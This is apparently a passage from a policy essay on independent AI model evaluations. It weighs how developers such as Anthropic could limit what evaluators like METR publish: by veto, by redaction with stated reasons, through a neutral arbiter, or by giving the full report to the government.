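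The objection that developers will stop inviting evaluators is harder to answer, because a voluntary system allows them to. The public learned more from METR's redacted assessment than it would have from no assessment. An evaluator that insists on full freedom to publish may not be invited, and would then have no findings to report.

But Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly promised independence, and would face some consequences for breaking that promise. Anthropic announced looser terms two days after the Reuters report, although its talks had apparently begun to make progress before then. A less prominent developer that has promised nothing could decline. Only a legal duty to admit evaluators would remove the threat entirely.

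### Four ways to decide what stays secret

Suppose METR wants to publish its analysis of bottlenecks in Anthropic's research and Anthropic objects.

With a veto, Anthropic could suppress the whole assessment, including the conclusion that it was moving about twice as fast. A veto protects every secret, but it also lets a company hide bad news that contains no secrets. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR, so it evidently doesn't consider one essential. It could also give up its veto over new firms and keep only a right to comment.

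Redaction with stated reasons is closer to the terms Anthropic announced in October, and to SB 53's rule for documents that developers publish themselves. Anthropic would remove only the sensitive passages and explain why. Readers would know that an analysis of bottlenecks existed, and METR could say whether it thought the removal was justified. This is quick and cheap, but the passage stays hidden even if METR calls the removal unjustified.

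A neutral arbiter could overrule Anthropic. The arbiter would read the passage and weigh the need for secrecy against the public's need to know, much as the NLRB does when an employer cites confidentiality. The arbiter might compromise by letting METR name the possible bottlenecks it examined but not publish the measurements. Suitable arbiters would be scarce. The contract would also need a deadline of perhaps two weeks, because AI develops so quickly that a long dispute would have much the same effect as a redaction.

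METR could also give the full report to the government and publish a summary. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see the unredacted assessment, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then act on the evidence. But governments have their own reasons for secrecy, and the US administration has refused to release information even about its framework for testing models. The evaluator should write the summary, because officials could leave out a risk they were neglecting.

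These methods work better together. Developers could be barred from redacting the evaluator's main conclusions, an arbiter could settle disputes about the evidence, and a regulator could receive a full copy. Most reports would never need the arbiter. Anthropic, for example, removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

Redactions could also expire. A passage that would help a rival in November 2026 may no longer do so two years later. The evaluator could then publish it, unless it still contained something dangerous, and readers could check whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion.
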